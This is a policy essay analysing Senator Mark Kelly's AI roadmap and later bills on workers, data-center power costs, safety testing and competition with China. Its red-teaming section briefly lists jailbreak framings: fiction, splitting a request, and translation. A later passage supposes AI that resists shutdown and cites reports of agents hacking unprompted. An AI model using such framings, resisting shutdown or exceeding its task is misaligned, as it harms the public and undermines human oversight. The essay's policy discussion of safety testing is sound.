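- the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey would ask employers about the occupations and wages of people who join and leave, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI
- the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same people for many years, would add questions about AI

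The questions about occupations and wages are probably the most useful. An employer who has to say how many layoffs were due to AI may not know, or may favor one answer because investors would rather hear about AI than falling sales, or because a union would object more to AI. With reliable data on who is leaving which occupation, researchers could compare companies that use a lot of AI with companies that don't, without relying on anyone's explanation. The surveys would cost money, but agencies could start them without waiting for Kelly's proposed taxes. Erika McEntarfer, who led the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, later endorsed Kelly's bill.

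Kelly wrote the other letter with Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican representative from Pennsylvania. They asked the Trump administration to build the AI principles of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, into federal policy and purchasing. According to Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, workers should know how their employer uses AI and what data it collects, and should have recourse when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or employment. Kelly had called for "guardrails" against intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management in the roadmap, but hadn't made them a numbered recommendation. The letter doesn't oblige the administration to act, but the point about purchasing is shrewd because the government can set conditions for its suppliers without a new law covering every workplace.

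### How a data center reaches a household's electricity bill

Kelly's principle of fair cost sharing would spare communities from having "to gamble on AI's success" when a data center needs new equipment. Normally, when a utility builds a power plant or line, state regulators let it recover the cost, plus a return for its investors, from its customers over many years. A large data center can require new plants, transmission lines and local transformers, and all ratepayers can end up sharing the cost, as Representative Kathy Castor's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) explains.

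Suppose a utility with 500,000 households builds equipment for a data center at a cost of $60 million a year, and the data center uses a quarter of the utility's electricity. If regulators divide the cost in proportion to electricity use, the data center pays $15 million and the households pay $45 million, or $90 each a year. If the data center then closes, the utility still has to pay off the equipment, and the households have to cover the whole $60 million, or $120 each. A cost left to other customers in this way is called a stranded cost.

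| Arrangement | Each household pays while the data center runs | Each household pays after it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the cost by use | $90 a year | $120 a year |
| The data center pays the full cost, but only while it operates | $0 | $120 a year |
| The data center signs a long contract to pay whether or not it uses the power | $0 | $0, if the company can still pay |

Charging data centers the full cost therefore solves only part of the problem, and Kelly is right to mention stranded costs separately. But where a grid has spare capacity, a data center can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for existing lines.

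In March 2026 large technology companies signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to a Senate resolution on congress.wiki (2026), the signatories would pay whether or not they used the electricity, as in the last row of the table. Urbach reported that Kelly had dismissed the agreement as a "handshake deal". Its terms are close to what he asks for in the roadmap, but he complained that such a promise would not be enough to protect ratepayers.

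### Reliable power and the 50 gigawatts

Under his principle of sustainable and reliable infrastructure, Kelly recommends new sources of power, a stronger grid and research into more efficient data centers. He writes that solar power and batteries, which made up most of the capacity developers were adding, can't reliably run the AI industry alone, so he favors geothermal and nuclear power. But new reactors are unlikely to supply much by 2030, and he calls for "near-term solutions" without naming any. One endnote refers to a report on the rush to build gas plants. He also wants data centers to support the grid with their batteries and backup generators when demand is high.

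The urgency comes from Kelly's forecast that data centers could go from using about 4 percent of the nation's electricity to 12 percent by 2030. Both figures are defensible. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, his source for the present share, estimated it at 4.4 percent in 2023 and expected between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast was lower, implying about 9 percent in 2030.

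Kelly is less careful when he writes that "over 50 gigawatts of new generation will be needed" within five years, because he presents the top of a forecast range as certain. Americans use about 470 gigawatts on average. An increase from 4 to 12 percent of that is about 38 gigawatts, and because power plants don't run all the time, 50 gigawatts of new capacity is reasonable for the highest forecast. At 9 percent, the increase would be about 24 gigawatts. The endnote leads to a report published by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to data centers and so benefits from high forecasts.

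### Is the obstacle money or regulation?

Kelly recommends "financing mechanisms" that would let utilities raise capital quickly without overcharging the places that host data centers. The Reason Foundation replied that a shortage of capital is not the real problem. It cited the energy economist Lynne Kiesling, who argued that data centers could pause work or move it to hours when electricity is plentiful, which would reduce the need for expensive plants that run only at peak times. Companies would do this more if they were paid to, but electricity market rules severely limit such payments. Reason argued that federal financing would leave those rules in place and shift the risk of failed projects from utilities and their customers to taxpayers.

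This is a good criticism of the roadmap, which recommends research on "flexible energy management" but proposes no change to the rules that discourage it. But even a flexible data center needs new equipment to connect it to the grid, and somebody has to pay for that. Congress also can't easily make the changes Reason wants, because states regulate most of what households and businesses pay for electricity.

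The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Castor and the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans introduced in the House, would require state utility commissions only to consider a strategy for making data centers cover their own costs. It passed in committee by 52 votes to 0, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026). By mid-September the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3, according to Hale (2026) in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. On 17 September a Senate Democrat blocked a bipartisan bill on the same subject, according to Weaver (2026) in *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*.

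Arizona passed its own law in 2026. It requires utilities to report on data-center growth to the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates them, and gives the commission the final say over the rules for data-center contracts. Priest, in *The latest utility transparency measure may be bipartisan*, found that the people involved disagreed about whether the law would achieve much. It overlaps with Kelly's recommendation for public reporting on energy and water, and it puts the decision where Reason thinks it belongs.

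### What happened to the infrastructure money

In March 2026 Kelly still said that a dedicated fund could keep utilities from raising rates to cover new power generation and distribution, according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*. Six months later, he no longer said this in the speech that previewed his bill, and instead listed training, paid service and support for people whose jobs disappear (Blog for Arizona, *Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a Secure and Regulated AI System*, 2026). The bill's programs also omit power and water, though Roll Call quotes "community benefits" among its stated purposes. A future council might try to interpret that phrase to include a water system, but a town could hardly plan on it.

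Kelly may have decided that infrastructure belonged in separate legislation. His third principle, community partnership, is that data centers should not compete with residents for power and water. He writes that a data center can use 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as 10,000 to 50,000 people. The upper figure is the realistic one, since an American uses about 80 to 100 gallons a day at home.

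In 2026 Kelly previewed a bill based on this principle at a festival run by Seed AI. According to his *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation*, developers and residents would meet at the start of a project to settle what it means for energy, water and jobs. Developers would make commitments such as hiring locally, paying for infrastructure and keeping utility rates low. The process would have clear timelines, and the agreements would be enforceable.

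The bill could ease the tension in Kelly's roadmap between faster permits and more consultation. A developer that agrees on terms with a community early has less reason to fear a lawsuit or a hostile council vote later. Federal rules could also help small towns, which have little bargaining power when a company can threaten to build in the next county. Much would depend on who signs for the community and what happens to a company that breaks its promises, neither of which Kelly specified in his preview. He does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December 2026.

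## AI safety, competition with China and Kelly's public argument

Senator Mark Kelly devotes two pages of his 2025 roadmap to AI safety, and his argument is largely commercial. If AI harms people, he writes, Americans will lose trust in it and adoption will slow. The chapter, "Earning Public Trust in AI", cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust AI. Its endnotes cite a New York Times story about a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT, a Reuters investigation of Meta guidelines that let chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children, and an FBI warning about criminals who use generative AI for financial fraud.

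The KPMG survey only weakly supports the claim about adoption. In the 47 countries surveyed, 66 percent of people used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth regularly used AI without trusting it. Distrust also hurts a company only if it drives customers away, and a retiree who loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice never chose the company whose software produced the voice. Concern for its reputation may lead a company to protect teenagers who use its chatbot, but it will do less for victims of fraud. That is a good reason for Kelly to suggest a legal requirement as well.

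### Testing models before release

Kelly suggests requiring pre-release red-teaming by "trusted entities", including government agencies that the AI Horizon Fund would support. He mentions national laboratories and public safety agencies as institutions with relevant experience.

A red team might ask an unreleased model how to make a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the testers can present the request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts or translate it into another language. The developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and the testers try again. Government scientists are especially useful for testing knowledge of nuclear weapons, because they know which details are secret and a company's staff mostly don't. When Kelly wrote, Anthropic had already let the National Nuclear Security Administration test its models, and in 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the federal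 AI Safety Institute early access to theirs. Kelly's idea would make such testing compulsory.

It fits the harms in his endnotes less well. The teenager in the Times story talked to ChatGPT for months, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a short test might miss the problem. At Meta, employees had written and approved the guidelines, so an inspector could have found the problem by reading them. Fraud is even harder to test for, because a model that can write a persuasive email for a charity can also write one for a swindler. Kelly also calls for "ongoing monitoring for harms" after release, which would probably help more with all three, but he doesn't say who would do the monitoring.

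The chapter has no numbered recommendations. Kelly doesn't say how capable a model would have to be before a developer had to submit it, which agency would enforce the rule, or whether the agency could stop the release of a model that failed. Twelve days after the roadmap came out, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much more specific Senate bill. It would assign the testing to the Department of Energy and cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that deployed such a model without taking part in the testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

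Kelly returned to AI safety in a 2026 Substack essay, after President Trump abandoned an executive order that would reportedly have let agencies test some frontier models before release if the developers agreed. He wrote that when the stakes are high, "You test. You plan. You ask hard questions." In excerpts included in *READ*, his press release about the essay, he says voluntary testing doesn't go "nearly far enough". This position is firmer than the roadmap's, which called mandatory red-teaming only "one approach". But as of early December 2026, he doesn't appear to have put a testing requirement into a bill.

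"AI for America" also doesn't discuss people losing control of an AI system, for example one that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend and resists being shut down. The idea was familiar in Washington by 2025. Sam Altman and Bill Gates, who were both guests at the Senate session that Kelly says led to his white paper, had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Testing before release would come late for this danger, since a company may run a new model internally for weeks before the public sees it. By September 2026 there were reports of AI agents hacking without being prompted to, and Roll Call listed these reports among the reasons for growing public attention to AI safety.

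### Six questions and some later answers

The trust chapter ends with six questions for experts, industry and the public:

- how to use AI on the battlefield
- how to protect children from unsuitable or dangerous technology
- how to prevent criminal uses
- how to keep AI from being misused in elections or to damage democracy
- who is accountable when AI leads to real-life harm
- how governments should guard against and respond to serious incidents and new threats

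Kelly, who flew 39 combat missions in the Gulf War and sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, was asked at Brookings in March 2026 about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump had ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic, and the company had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk.

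Kelly agreed with Anthropic that a contractor could reasonably set such limits, though he thought the two sides should have discussed them at the start. He also agreed that a human should supervise these weapons where possible, but he allowed exceptions for decisions that have to be made very fast. His example was a missile that American aircraft fired over his head in 1991 before the Iraqis had switched on their radar. Once the radar came on, the missile found it and steered toward it without further orders.

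The example shows that some automation in weapons is old, but it's an easy case. A radar emits a recognisable signal and is usually a military target, while software that picks out individual people has to make much harder distinctions. An exception for speed could also become the rule, because an enemy with faster machines can make almost any decision urgent. Kelly said he was working on language for the annual defense bill. He has also added measures to the 2027 intelligence authorization bill on how intelligence agencies use AI, including in decisions with potentially lethal consequences. The bill passed in committee with strong bipartisan support, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

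On crime, Kelly introduced the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which would require companies to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI, safeguard sensitive conversations and address deceptive design. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the bill "absolutely a positive step forward" at a hearing covered in Kelly's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced*. The bill could help an older person who has mistaken a company's chatbot for a human adviser. But it would do little about the fraud the FBI warned of, because a criminal who clones a grandson's voice won't disclose that the voice is artificial.

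When Kelly raised the question of accountability, the parents of the teenager in the Times story had already sued OpenAI. Several parties can contribute to such a harm, including the model's developer, a company that builds an app on the model and the app's user. Kelly doesn't say how the law should divide responsibility among them. He also doesn't propose anything on elections.

States have gone further on serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law adds annual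 independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

Kelly's red-teaming would be stricter than these duties in one respect, because outsiders would examine each new model before its public release, while a yearly audit could miss several releases. But the states have settled which companies the rules cover, how quickly they must report and what happens if they don't.

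### How helping workers is supposed to keep America ahead of China

The roadmap bases its argument about competition on a cycle. AI companies pay into the fund, which trains workers and builds power supplies, and the additional workers and electricity allow the industry to grow. Responsible deployment builds trust, so more people use AI and the companies earn more. Senator Mark Kelly says this cycle "secures American dominance on the global stage". In his launch statement, he said that such investment "will guarantee" that America remains the leader in AI innovation.

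No investment can guarantee that, but the case is strongest for electricity. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50 gigawatts from large plants. Much of China's addition was solar, which on average produces well below its maximum, but the gap is still very large. At Brookings, Kelly said that the two main utilities in the Phoenix area each had about eight gigawatts, and that companies hoping to move there wanted another eight from each within five years.

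The case that training would help the United States compete is also fairly direct. Kelly said at Brookings that TSMC and Intel were having difficulty finding workers for their new chip factories in Arizona, and a factory that can't hire technicians can't run at full capacity. How better unemployment benefits would help is less clear. They might make voters less hostile to AI and so reduce the pressure to restrict it, but that depends on several guesses about politics. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made the connection in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the set of endorsements for his bill. She wrote that the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition", but she didn't explain why.

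Kelly therefore weakened his argument about China when he left electricity out of the programs in his 2026 bill. The change was easy to miss, and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, still described the fund as paying for power and water infrastructure, as it would have under the roadmap.

Competition with China can also be an argument against the testing Kelly wants. At the same Brookings event, Thomas Wright, a former National Security Council official, said that leaders of AI labs would like more time to test their models rigorously but feel they can't fall behind China. Kelly usually answers that safeguards are part of innovating responsibly. That answer is convincing if testing takes a few weeks and prevents a failure that would set the industry back by months, but less so if understaffed agencies keep models waiting in a queue. This is a reason to give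 the testers a dependable budget, which the roadmap's fund would have provided.

A lead in AI is also worth little if another country can steal it. Kelly and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency prepare to detect and counter attempts to steal or exploit American AI. Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* presents the bill as an outgrowth of the roadmap. The bill is more closely connected to China than most of the roadmap's own recommendations and needs no tax on AI companies, which probably made it easier for Kelly to find a Republican partner.

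In a speech at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Kelly framed the competition with China in moral terms. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that he wanted both AI and the standards for developing it to reflect "American" values. He called for "clear enforceable standards" on civil rights and privacy. At Brookings he made a similar point about the military, saying that the United States is not Russia, China or North Korea and that its standards help its relations with allies.

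### From a partnership to "nobody is steering the ship"

Kelly first presented the roadmap publicly on stage with Axios on 17 September 2025. He was friendly to the industry and called the fund a partnership. He warned that without the right framework, China would lead the world in AI "and we will fall behind".

Kelly argued that day, Axios reported, that mass unemployment would leave AI companies without customers. That is true of the industry as a whole, but it gives any one company little reason to pay to support displaced workers. Suppose a company sells $1 million of AI services to an employer who then cuts 50 jobs that paid $50,000 each. The workers lose $2.5 million in wages. Even if 1 percent of that money would have reached the AI company through their spending, the company loses only $25,000, far less than the $1 million it received. Each company can make the same calculation and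 hope that others will support the workers. His argument is therefore a better case for a compulsory tax than for the partnership he was describing.

By the time Kelly appeared at Brookings in March 2026, he had a new comparison, to social media. He said that lawmakers had done nothing about it for 20 years and that nobody liked the result. He had been asking parents of young children whether they would rather their children smoked or used social media as teenagers, and about half chose smoking. He also repeated the point about customers.

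Much of what he said there was more hopeful. He noted that higher productivity had historically created jobs, and said that anyone who claimed to know what AI would do was probably lying. When a physician asked about AI in health care, Kelly suggested that a medical AI might help people who had lost their insurance, perhaps even with renewing prescriptions. The idea is humane, but it would give the least tested kind of care to people who have no doctor to catch a mistake. The roadmap's chapter on trust would be a good starting point for deciding what tests such a system must pass before patients use it.

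Later that spring, Kelly spoke again about putting workers and communities at the center of AI in an interview with Bob Costa of CBS at Semafor World Economy 2026. His office published excerpts. At the American AI Festival, he previewed his bill on data centers and communities and said that leading in AI meant investing in "the people, workers, and systems" behind it, according to his office.

On 22 September 2026 Kelly gave a much darker speech in the Senate, and Blog for Arizona published long passages of it. He began by describing what it was like to sit on top of four and a half million pounds of fuel in the space shuttle, where an astronaut learns to listen "when the alarms are telling you something isn't right". He told the Senate that "nobody is steering the ship" and that "no one else is coming to the rescue". He said people in the industry were talking about a chance that AI "will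 kill us all by the end of the decade", while the White House lobbied against regulation and the president called Americans' fears a hoax. He also attacked House Speaker Mike Johnson for proposing a summit and then leaving for a seven-week recess.

In the speech, Kelly described the fear that AI will take people's jobs and the fear that it could kill people, but the bill he announced addresses only the first. He spoke of Arizonans who wake up wondering whether their job will be automated that day, and the bill offers such workers training, paid service and higher unemployment benefits. Nothing in Roll Call's account of the bill would require a company to test a dangerous model, report an incident or shut a system down. Compensating workers, however generously, does not help find the fault in an AI system that could kill people.

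Kelly could reasonably reply that one bill needn't do everything, and he had already called for stronger testing in his Substack essay. Other senators were proposing more direct measures that month. On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, for an AI "kill switch" (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The day after Kelly's speech, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

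Kelly's bill was no more likely to pass than these. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Kelly would therefore have lost little by adding his roadmap's red-teaming requirement to the bill, which would have brought it closer to his speech.

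In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, published in TIME on 4 December 2026, Kelly (2026) wrote that if the country is in a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". At Axios he had described a contest that China could win by taking the lead in AI. By the standard he set in TIME, the United States could stay ahead of China and still lose if AI did not create that opportunity.
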